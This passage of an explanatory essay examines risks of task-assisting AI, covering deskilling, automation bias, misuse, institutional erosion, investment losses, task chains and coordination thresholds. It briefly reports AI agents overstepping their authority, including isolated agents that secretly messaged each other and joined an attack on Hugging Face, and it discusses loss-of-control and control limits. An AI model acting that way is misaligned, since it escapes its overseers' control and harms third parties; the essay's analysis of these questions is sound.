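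### Whether experts lose their skills

Experienced workers may also lose skills if AI does part of their work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers doctors who examine the bowel with a camera at four centres in Poland. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors used it for some examinations but not others.

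The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

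This result is worrying, but it is not strong evidence that AI made the doctors less skilled. Only 19 doctors took part, and the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the researchers did not measure. The centres also did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Either something else had changed, or the doctors had become less attentive in general.

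All the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the study doesn't show the effect on people who learn with AI from the start. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years. A change in habits, such as waiting for the system to mark a growth, seems more likely than forgetting how to recognise one, and it might be easier to reverse. If the loss is real, it matters wherever people are relied on to check AI, because they have to notice what it misses.

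Using AI does not always weaken people's skills. During outages of the customer-support assistant studied by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, staff who had used it still worked faster than they had before it was introduced. The assistant had shown them replies they could remember and reuse, whereas software that marks a doctor's screen does part of the searching for the doctor.

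## What other harm can it do?

Besides causing some people to lose jobs or skills, AI that only assists can lead people to accept its mistakes, help some of them do harm, gradually weaken institutions, and lose investors a lot of money. If AI remains an assistant, people are less likely to lose control of it than of a transformative system, but they can still misuse it or rely on it too much, and investors are more likely to be disappointed.

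### Why people accept wrong answers

Checking AI's work takes time, and most of that work is right. Suppose an output has a probability $q$ of being wrong, a missed error costs $L$, and a check that would catch any error costs $c$. The check is worth doing only if

$$qL > c.$$

In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a full check takes 27 minutes, and skipping it loses an average of 30 minutes when 5% of drafts contain an error. Each missed error must therefore lose ten hours. If AI improved until only 2% of drafts were wrong, skipping the check would lose an average of 12 minutes. Checking would no longer be worthwhile, so that 2% would go out with their errors uncorrected.

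Skipping the check may be reasonable if the person who skips it also bears the loss from any errors. But a lawyer who doesn't check a contract saves 27 minutes, while the client may bear most of the loss. People also rarely know the true error rate. *Counting the Bandages* tested the effect of a wrong estimate on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the reviewer's assumed error rate was 3% and the true rate was 30%, it checked much less, and errors got through in 22.5% of cases instead of none. It corrected the error every time it looked up the relevant line, so errors got through only because it checked too little.

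Doctors make similar mistakes, even with training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

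If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the doctors lost an average of about 28 points on each. But AI would not normally make a serious error in half of a doctor's cases. The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether unreliable AI is worse than no AI.

People can fail to notice that an AI assistant is always wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model that argued for answers the researchers had chosen. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, while one with a record of being wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures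 were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two kinds of model were equally persuasive.

The questions were so hard that people in an earlier test got only 47% of them right, about what they would have got by guessing between the two possible answers. The result therefore applies best to advice that people cannot judge for themselves, which includes much of what clients and patients receive.

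Telling people to be more sceptical may not help either, because they may also reject correct advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected about 39% of the wrong advice, but also 28% of the correct advice. They responded appropriately in about 64% of trials, and would have done so in 75% if they had accepted all the advice. Changing how the advice was presented affected how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

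Feedback and rewards somewhat reduce people's reliance on faulty AI advice. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the habit of adopting AI's answers with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes their experiment with 450 people, who rejected 42% of faulty advice when given a small cash bonus and immediate feedback, compared with 20% without them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI was usually wrong. Without a reward for accuracy, people with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. Rewarding accuracy made them rely on the AI less.

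Outside an experiment, feedback may come too late to be useful. A badly drafted contract clause might cause no trouble until the parties have a dispute years later. One alternative is to warn people about particular answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 doctors, some of whom were given information about ChatGPT's general accuracy and a rating of each recommendation based on three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This looks promising, but it would work less well when all the models make the same mistake.

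More accurate AI will make fewer errors, but people may miss a larger share of those that remain. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare faults. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that showing them the AI's reasons does not reliably help. Human checking could therefore become less effective as AI moves on to harder work, where mistakes are likely to matter most.

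### Help for people who want to do harm

An assistant can also do exactly what its user wants when the user wants something harmful. It doesn't need goals of its own for this, only skill or labour that the user lacks. Bengio and colleagues find that people already use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and cyberattacks, although there is little systematic data on how often this happens or how much damage it does. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

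*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps novices with real laboratory work. The study randomly gave 77 of 153 people with little laboratory experience access to the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

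Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial is only weak evidence that AI gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

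Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often suggested wrong materials and genetic sequences, and a novice might not notice the errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

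The trial doesn't show how much the models of late 2026 would help, since the newest one it used came out in August 2025. Later models may make fewer of these mistakes, and people have become more practised at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. On the other hand, they supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the steps into a complete project. Someone working in secret would have to find a laboratory, get the materials and combine the steps.

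The evidence on persuasion is much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 online conversations. In most of these, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. AI moved their views 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance, and could win up to £1,000.

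AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants mostly could not tell which persuaders were making false claims.

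In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence. This is some evidence against a prediction in the guide to AI as Normal Technology that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But the sacrifice here was very small, and it was for a good cause.

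The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on political views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months Hackenburg and colleagues could detect no effect on new donations. The participants were paid volunteers, and a campaign would struggle to get most voters to chat with a stranger for 14 minutes. The main danger is probably that AI makes such conversations cheap enough to repeat many times. Fraudsters and political campaigns no longer need a person for each conversation, only a few people to choose the targets and the message.

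### Small harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) argues that AI could cause a catastrophe without any single decisive event. Manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption might each be manageable, but together they could weaken institutions until society collapses from a shock it would otherwise have survived. She calls this "accumulative" risk, as opposed to "decisive" risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system.

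*Flow-by-Flow* gives a simple example of how AI might strain an institution. If AI triples the number of applications to a review agency, while better screening halves the agency's error rate, the agency approves 1.5 times as many harmful applications as before. This makes the public less safe even though each decision is more reliable.

Whether harms like this accumulate depends on how fast institutions recover. Suppose AI does $d$ units of damage to an institution each year, and the institution repairs a share $r$ of the total. The damage then levels off at

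$$\frac{d}{r}.$$

If an institution suffers 5 units of new damage a year and repairs 20% of its accumulated damage each year, the accumulated damage levels off at 25 units. Doubling the new damage raises that level to 50. If the doubled damage also weakens the institution's ability to repair itself, so that it repairs only 10% a year, the level rises to 100. Kasirzadeh's argument is strongest where harms interact in this way. For example, false claims might make voters less willing to fund the agencies and news organisations that would otherwise expose those claims.

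The argument's main weakness is that nobody knows these rates or how much damage an institution can take. Almost any run of bad news could look like the early stages of an accumulative catastrophe, so the theory is hard to test. Institutions have also adapted to disruptive technologies before, including printing, radio and the internet, though sometimes after a lot of harm. The argument is a good reason to track harms together instead of one at a time, but it gives little indication of how likely a collapse is.

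*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), describes another gradual route to catastrophe. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did more of this work, institutions would have less reason to serve people's interests. Each firm or government might replace people to keep up with its competitors, so people could lose most of their influence even if no AI system tried to take it.

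One objection is that influence doesn't depend only on work, since retired people still have votes, savings and legal rights. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that these protections depend on a state that still needs most of its citizens. Some governments that rely on oil revenue are much less accountable to their people, and a government that relied on taxes from AI companies might become less accountable too. But Norway has remained a strong democracy despite its large oil revenue, which suggests that the quality of a country's existing institutions matters.

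A bigger problem with applying the argument to task-assisting AI is that the argument depends on AI replacing people. If people still set, connect and check the work, firms and governments still need them. The argument would apply if assistance gradually turned into replacement, or if people kept approving AI's decisions without really examining them. The experiments on over-reliance make the second possibility more plausible, though they only cover individual decisions.

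### What happens if the investment doesn't pay off

AI could also harm the economy if it is less profitable than investors expect. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. They think progress could plausibly slow or level off by 2030, for example because of data or energy shortages, but that it could also continue or speed up.

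Suppose companies spend $500 billion a year on data centres that last five years. After five years, they need to earn $500 billion a year beyond running costs to recover what they spend. The table compares this amount with the two main estimates of AI's effect on productivity, assuming a US economy of about $30 trillion and a world economy of about $115 trillion.

| Estimate of the productivity gain after ten years | Annual value in the US | Annual value if the whole world gained as much | Share of the world gain needed to recover $500 billion |
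|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu: 0.66% | $0.2 trillion | $0.8 trillion | 66% |
| Aghion and Bunel: 6.8% | $2.0 trillion | $7.8 trillion | 6% |

The investment could easily pay for itself if Aghion and Bunel's estimate is right. If Acemoglu's is right, AI companies would have to collect about two thirds of everything their customers gained worldwide to recover it, which is unlikely if they compete on price. This comparison is rough, because AI companies can also earn money from advertising and from consumers whose benefits don't appear in productivity figures. But investors who expect transformative AI would plan for much larger returns, so they could lose heavily even if AI turned out to be a useful assistant.

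The losses could spread beyond the AI companies' shareholders. Lenders would lose money if the companies had borrowed to build, and falling share prices would make many households poorer. Because building data centres has added to recent US growth, a sudden stop would also slow the economy, at least for a while. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. Many went bankrupt, but the cable remained useful for decades. AI chips go out of date much faster, so a similar bust in AI would probably leave less of value behind.

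Cheap computing after a crash might help AI spread, and customers might benefit from low prices. The harm would depend mostly on how much of the investment was funded by debt and who held that debt.

### Which risks are smaller with an assistant

The main risk that shrinks if AI only assists is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot easily stop them. A contract-review tool has little opportunity to do this if it starts when a lawyer opens a file and its output has no effect until the lawyer acts on it. Even if the tool had harmful goals, it could pursue them only through the lawyer's actions.

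Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar idea to more advanced AI. They distinguish control from alignment, which means building AI whose goals match what people want. In the guide to AI as Normal Technology, they argue that people can control AI without aligning it, and that doing so doesn't seem particularly hard. For example, a firm can limit which files a system can open, how much it can spend, and which actions need approval.

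The evidence on over-reliance casts doubt on controls that depend on a person noticing a problem. It matters less for spending limits, which work whether or not anyone is paying attention. But strict limits make AI less useful, and firms have commercial reasons to relax them. In 2026, some AI agents acted outside the authority people had given them, and systems that do this no longer count as assistants.

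Keeping AI as an assistant does much less to prevent misuse, since a fraudster can assign and check its work as well as a lawyer can. It may even increase over-reliance, because the arrangement is only as safe as the human checking.

### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making society more resilient to AI's harms, so that it can limit the damage and recover quickly. Their main reason is that nobody can predict these harms very well. The guide to AI as Normal Technology notes that AI companions, and the harm chatbots can do by flattering their users, took most observers by surprise. Many people had expected manipulated elections soon, but these had not materialised when the guide was written. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the 2021 forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, were remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about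 its social effects.

They add that AI does harm when people deploy it, not when developers build it, so hospitals, courts, banks and regulators have chances to intervene. A hospital could plant known errors in AI recommendations to test whether its doctors catch them. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whatever AI the customer has consulted. Banks can hold enough capital to survive a collapse in AI investment. Measures like these would be useful under a wide range of forecasts.

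Critics usually reply that resilience fails if Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is wrong, because resilience depends on harms being small enough to survive and slow enough to learn from. If AI systems improved themselves rapidly, institutions might have no time to adapt, and the first serious failure could be irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong. They still think rapid self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the limits outside the AI system would remain.

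This reply shows that resilience may not be enough, but not that it is a bad policy. A government could both screen DNA orders and prepare emergency limits on the most powerful systems. The two approaches conflict mainly over access to AI. Restricting advanced models to a few companies could keep them from criminals, but Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their original essay that it would also concentrate power and make society depend on those companies' defences.

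Better monitoring could reduce the harm from being wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, their project for testing AI agents, into an early-warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to have transformative effects in a particular field. They acknowledge that if agents reached that point, their own argument would be much harder to defend. A warning would be useful only if it came early enough for governments to act. Fast progress inside AI companies could make that difficult, because outsiders cannot test models they don't have access to.

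## Can small improvements add up to transformative AI?

Small improvements could add up to a transformation if they let firms stop checking each step of the work, let AI systems organise themselves into whole firms, or let AI speed up its own development. Economic models suggest that jobs could change suddenly even if AI improved smoothly. There is some evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but so far little evidence of sudden change elsewhere.

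### Handing over several steps at once

When AI does one step of a job, a person has to ask for the work and check the result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models firms that hand AI several adjoining steps, called a chain, and check only the result of the last one. For example, a lawyer might have AI find the relevant contracts, extract the payment terms and write a summary. The lawyer would then read only the summary.

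A chain works only if every step in it succeeds. If the steps fail independently and the person tries again until the result is right, the expected human time is

$$\frac{t}{q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n},$$

where $t$ is the time it takes to request and check the final step and each $q$ is the chance that AI gets one step right. Ten steps with a 90% chance each succeed together only 35% of the time, so the person needs 2.9 attempts on average. At 99% each, they succeed together 90% of the time, and the person needs 1.1 attempts.

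A chain has the advantage of needing only one check per attempt. Suppose a task has 100 steps that each take 30 minutes by hand, or 50 hours altogether. Suppose also that requesting and checking the AI's work takes 12 minutes, no matter how many steps it covers.

| Success rate per step | Chance that ten steps all succeed | Human time, checking every step | Best number of steps per check | Human time with that many steps per check |
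|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 40 hours | 1 or 2 | 40 hours |
| 80% | 11% | 25 hours | 4 or 5 | 12 hours |
| 90% | 35% | 22 hours | 9 or 10 | 5.7 hours |
| 99% | 90% | 20 hours | 99 or 100 | 33 minutes |

Raising an AI's success rate on each step from 90% to 99% hardly helps someone who checks every step, but it cuts the human time by a factor of ten for someone who lets the AI complete a chain of steps before checking the result. The best length for a chain is roughly one divided by the failure rate per step, so halving the failure rate doubles the amount of work a person can hand over at once.

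This change would be very large but gradual. If the failure rate of each step halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, as it has for the written tasks Mertens and colleagues tested, the tenfold fall in human time would take seven to nine years.

### When one hard step holds up the rest

Change can be more sudden if the steps differ in difficulty. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps. The first is short, needs an expert and is hard for AI. The second takes longer, needs less skill and is easy for AI. The table shows the cheapest way to organise the work as AI improves. Quality is the chance that AI succeeds at a step of standard difficulty.

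| AI quality | Cheapest arrangement | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | An expert and a less skilled worker each do one step by hand | 18 |
| 0.25 to 0.77 | The expert works by hand, and the other worker uses AI | Falls from 18 to 12.5 |
| Above 0.77 | The less skilled worker has AI do both steps and checks only the end | Falls from 12.5 to 2 |

At a quality of 0.77, the expert's job disappears. From that point the cost falls more than thirty times as fast, though it does not jump. A firm could therefore see modest savings for years and then reorganise after a small improvement in AI.

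The weak point of this example is its assumption that a less skilled worker can check AI's output. At the point where the firm drops the expert, AI gets the expert's step right only about 21% of the time, and the whole chain succeeds in about one attempt in six. The worker therefore has to recognise and reject about five failed attempts for each success. The experiments on over-reliance suggest that many people would accept some of these failures, so a sensible firm would probably keep the expert until AI was much more reliable than the model requires.

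The economy would also change more smoothly than any one firm, because the hard step differs from firm to firm. Many firms might still cross their thresholds at about the same time if they all used the same new model.

### Evidence that people use AI in chains

If chains matter, the order of the work should affect how much of it AI does. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take five hours by hand, and AI can do half of them perfectly but nearly always fails at the rest. Suppose also that each AI attempt takes an hour to manage. If the easy steps alternate with the hard ones, the job takes 30 hours with AI. If the five easy steps come one after another, it takes 26, because AI can do all five in one attempt.

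Demirer and colleagues tested this with roughly 18,000 tasks in 872 US occupations. They used records of conversations with Claude to see which tasks people do with AI, and asked GPT-5-mini to put each occupation's tasks in a realistic order. Their results fit the model in three ways:

- Tasks done with AI come in longer unbroken runs than they would by chance. The average run is 1.45 tasks, well above the average when the researchers shuffled the tasks at random.
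- Among occupations equally exposed to AI, those whose exposed tasks are more scattered do fewer tasks with AI. When their measure of scatter is 10 points higher, the share of tasks done with AI is 1.4 to 2.3 points lower.
- People are more likely to use AI for a given kind of task in occupations where they also use it for the neighbouring tasks.

This is reasonable evidence that the order of tasks matters, but weak evidence about chains. The conversation data don't show whether AI passed its output from one task to the next without anyone looking at it. At least 55% of the runs must be single tasks, since the average length is only 1.45 tasks. The result for scattered tasks also disappears when the researchers count only tasks that a language model can speed up without additional software. They do not claim that any of these relationships is causal.

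### Competence and coordination

People do most of the connecting between pieces of work, so AI that could do this might change firms more than AI that did each piece better. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) call skill at particular tasks "competence" and the ability to work well with others "coordination". All three work at Google DeepMind, which develops AI. Imas is also one of the two economists who suggested 4–5% as a reasonable baseline for growth.

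In their worked example, output per worker in a firm with $m$ workers, human or AI, is

$$L \times e^{1.75m/(1+m)} \times (1+m)^{y-1}.$$

Here $L$ is the workers' competence and $y$ is their average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the cost of keeping more people informed and working towards the same goal. Output per worker is highest when the firm has

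$$m^{*} = \frac{1.75}{1-y} - 1$$

workers. Competence does not appear in this formula, so doubling it doubles output but leaves the best size of firm unchanged. Better coordination makes the best size larger. It is 6 workers when $y$ is 0.75, about 17 when $y$ is 0.9, and 174 when $y$ is 0.99. Once $y$ reaches one, there is no limit, and a bigger firm always produces more per worker.

The example also shows how people can compete with AI that is better than the average person. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Weak spots greatly reduce competence in the model, so either one alone has a competence of only 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of both has a competence of 5. Adding more copies of one AI model does not help in this way, because they all have the same weak spots. Infobae's *Todos seremos jefes de agentes de IA* (2026) reports a test by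 the researchers in which 100 people answered questions in six fields. Pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs.

According to Imas and colleagues, improving AI's competence therefore mostly changes prices and pay, while improving its coordination can change which firms survive. In their example, AI that slightly outperforms the average person leaves everyone employed but lowers specialists' pay from 4.15 to 2.90 times the cost of running one copy of the AI. If AI then becomes better than everyone at both tasks, specialists' pay falls to 0.39 times that cost, even though AI firms still have only about seven workers. Their living standards would fall by less, because the goods they buy also become cheaper. But pay could still change greatly without any improvement in coordination.

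### How abrupt the coordination threshold would be

The paper describes two ways specialists could lose their jobs. In one, people and AI work in the same firm, and AI gradually replaces the specialists as its task skills improve. In the other, people and AI work in separate firms, and AI gets better at coordination. At a coordination level of about 0.85, AI-only firms become cheaper than human firms, the human firms close, and specialist employment drops from twelve to zero.

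"Gradually" here means without a jump, and the change can still be fast. In the first case, all the specialists are gone by the time AI's task skills have risen by 10%. In the second case, the sudden loss also comes well before coordination reaches one. That loss happens because people and AI work in competing firms, so a gain in competence that made AI-only firms cheaper could have the same effect.

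A single giant AI firm takes over the largest markets only if the coordination level is above one. This result is exact only in an infinitely large market. Just above one, size brings little advantage. At a level of 1.02, a very large firm that grew a million times larger would cut its cost per unit by only about 24%. In the model, any cost advantage wins the market. Real firms with higher costs can survive for decades, helped by loyal customers, regulation or a good location, so the takeover would probably be slower than in the model.

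*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) models a smoother change, in which AI helps human managers coordinate their staff. In this model, an editor who can manage about three reporters without AI can manage 20 with a lot of it, and the firm never changes suddenly. Farach cites a study of more than 3,100 US public firms, which found that firms reduced their layers of management after adopting AI. This suggests that AI can already affect how firms are organised while people remain in charge, but it doesn't show which model will better describe more capable AI.

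AI systems still coordinate badly. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of language models failed at 41–87% of tasks, and others in which adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39–70%. They also cite the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to agents working together. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues treat this as a failure of coordination because the agents were acting on false beliefs instead of doing their assigned work. But the incident also shows that large numbers of agents can organise themselves without anyone asking them to.

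*How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), the essay that accompanies the paper, presents coordination thresholds as the trigger for transformation. The paper is more cautious and says its scenarios are not empirical forecasts. Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure, a prediction that can already be roughly checked. So far, US payroll data show the opposite order among young workers, whose employment has fallen in jobs exposed to AI while base pay has changed little. Because the data are limited, this is only weak evidence against the prediction.

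### AI that speeds up AI research

If an AI assistant makes AI researchers more productive, they build a better assistant sooner, which makes them more productive again. This feedback loop does not require a sudden reorganisation of firms or a giant AI company. The question is whether each round of progress comes faster than the last.

Suppose the first generation of AI takes a year to develop, and each generation makes research 20% faster. If each new generation needs 30% more research than the one before, development slows despite the help from AI, and the tenth generation takes about 25 months. If each needs only 10% more research, the tenth takes about five and a half months. The feedback loop between AI and research is self-sustaining in the second case because AI speeds up research by more than the problems get harder.

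The two cases look almost the same at first, since the second generation takes 13 months in one and 11 in the other. A self-sustaining loop could therefore begin without a visible jump. Companies also keep adding staff and computers, which can speed up progress even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had led, and outsiders cannot easily repeat the measurement. The rise is large enough to suggest a real change in how Anthropic's researchers work, but the exact figure is uncertain.

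If the 26% of research work that Claude leads no longer took any human time, research could go 35% faster by Amdahl's law. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, it could go 83% faster. In practice the gain would be smaller, because supervising Claude takes time.

Anthropic says it has found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. METR estimates a 1.9-fold acceleration in the company's capability index, which is compatible with a doubling. But even a lasting doubling would not show that the loop was self-sustaining, since a single improvement in tools could raise the pace once without causing further acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

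Progress also appears to be getting more expensive. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) describes a chart in which $1 billion of AI spending bought 6.58 points on a capability index in 2024 but only 0.76 points in the third quarter of 2026, which implies that each point now costs almost nine times as much. This evidence is rough, because much of the spending may have gone to serving customers, and a point near the top of an index may represent a larger improvement than one near the bottom. But if the cost is rising this fast, AI has to make researchers much more productive just to keep progress steady.

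The loop might also stay within computing. EconoTimes reports estimates by Ben Jones and co-authors that wide use of current AI could double research output in some fields. If AI did all the work that requires no physical activity, output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, where laboratory work would limit it. AI research could therefore speed up greatly before most other sciences did. Better AI might eventually remove some of these physical limits, for example by designing robots that run experiments, but companies would still have to build the robots.

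### Whether agents outcompete tools

All three mechanisms become stronger as people do less of the setting, connecting and checking. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition will push developers in this direction. Unlike a tool, an agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each action. If an AI system takes 10 minutes to do a task and a person takes 30 minutes to approve it, approval takes 75% of the total time. If the AI becomes ten times faster, approval takes 97%, which is a strong reason to remove it.

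Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to look up, which experiments to run and which data to learn from. For example, a coding agent can run its program and use a failure to find the mistake, while a tool that only suggests code needs a programmer to report the failure.

Drexler, who pictured advanced AI as many separate services, took nearly the opposite view. He wrote that general agents offer "no compelling value" because a collection of services can provide the same abilities. He also thought competition would give people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. That seems right for slow decisions. A law firm that takes a month to decide whether to open a new office loses very little by having its partners make the final choice with advice from AI.

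Gwern's argument fits software development better. Developers have adopted agents quickly, and the company in He et al.'s study kept up with the extra code partly by having people review less of it. Infobae reports that Microsoft offered voluntary retirement to 60,000 employees, a quarter of its staff, as it moved towards having people direct agents instead of doing the work themselves. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described a team building a "software factory" that makes the product.

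Drexler's view fits the decisions people still make. Staff at Microsoft would still choose what the factory makes. So far, competition seems to be removing people from frequent, quick decisions much faster than from rare, important ones. But thousands of quick decisions can together determine what a company does, so keeping the important ones might preserve less control than it appears to.

Drexler's view also suggests that having only tools might not prevent a transformation. The AI services he describes could speed up their own development, so a world with only tools could still have the feedback loop, and perhaps very fast progress.

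### Proposals to build only tools

Some people want governments to stop AI development before it produces systems that people cannot control. The physicist Max Tegmark argues that developers should build "tool AI" and should have to show they can control more powerful systems before building them. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark and others, makes a similar case in the essay *Keep the Future Human*. He proposes not building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and limiting the computing power available for them.

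Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines tool AI as a combination of narrow systems, general systems about as capable as people, and "guaranteed control". Its examples include coding assistants, data-analysis platforms, and agents that are competent, narrow and controllable. This category is broader than task-assisting AI in some ways, because a controllable agent might do a lot of unchecked work. It is also stricter in requiring guaranteed control, which a contract-review tool can lack and still be a useful assistant.

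This kind of limit would be easier to apply to how models are trained than to how they are used. Regulators can find large data centres and could require developers to report what they train there. But once a general model exists, a customer can often turn it into an agent by adding software that lets it plan, use other programs and keep working. A rule against agents would have to cover both how a few companies build a model and how millions of customers use it.

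Having people check every step would also become a bigger disadvantage as AI improved. In the 100-step example, it takes about four times as much human time as using the best chains when AI succeeds at 90% of steps, and 37 times as much when AI succeeds at 99%. Firms would therefore have the strongest reason to avoid the rule when AI seemed most reliable. Governments would face the kind of national growth gap that RAND estimated between a world of tools and a world of agents.

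Firms might not be able to stop replacing workers on their own, even if they all wanted to. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that each firm gets the whole saving when it replaces a worker but bears only part of the harm when that worker has less to spend. Suppose ten similar firms share a market. Replacing one worker saves a firm $20,000 but costs the industry $50,000 in lost profits, spread equally among the ten. After its $5,000 share of the loss, the firm still gains $15,000, so it goes ahead, and the industry loses a net $30,000. If every firm does the same, they all end up worse off.

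Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on automation that makes each firm pay for the harm it causes others. In this example, the tax would be $45,000 per job. The argument depends on people losing work faster than they can find new jobs, and total employment showed little sign of that by mid-2026. A government could also support demand directly, such as through tax cuts or payments to people who lose their jobs. The example is more useful as an explanation of why voluntary restraint is unstable than as an estimate of the right tax.

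In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argue for slowing adoption without stopping it. They model a technology that raises productivity but may also do serious damage that is hard to reverse. Using it in a few industries first lets society learn how dangerous it is. If it proves safe, adoption should speed up.

A simple calculation shows the value of trying a technology on a small scale first. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being safe. If everyone adopts it, it brings gains of 10 a year for fifty years if it is safe, and losses of 30 a year over the same period if it is harmful. Gains and losses are proportional to adoption, which can't be undone. Introducing the technology everywhere at once has an expected value of 100. Trying it in a tenth of the economy for five years, and then expanding only if it is safe, has an expected value of 334. The trial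 gives up some gains but avoids most of the possible loss.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, society should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly, because there is more to lose from a mistake. Firms adopt too quickly by this standard when other people bear some of the damage. The argument is stronger for agents that could do lasting harm than for a contract-review tool that a firm can switch off.

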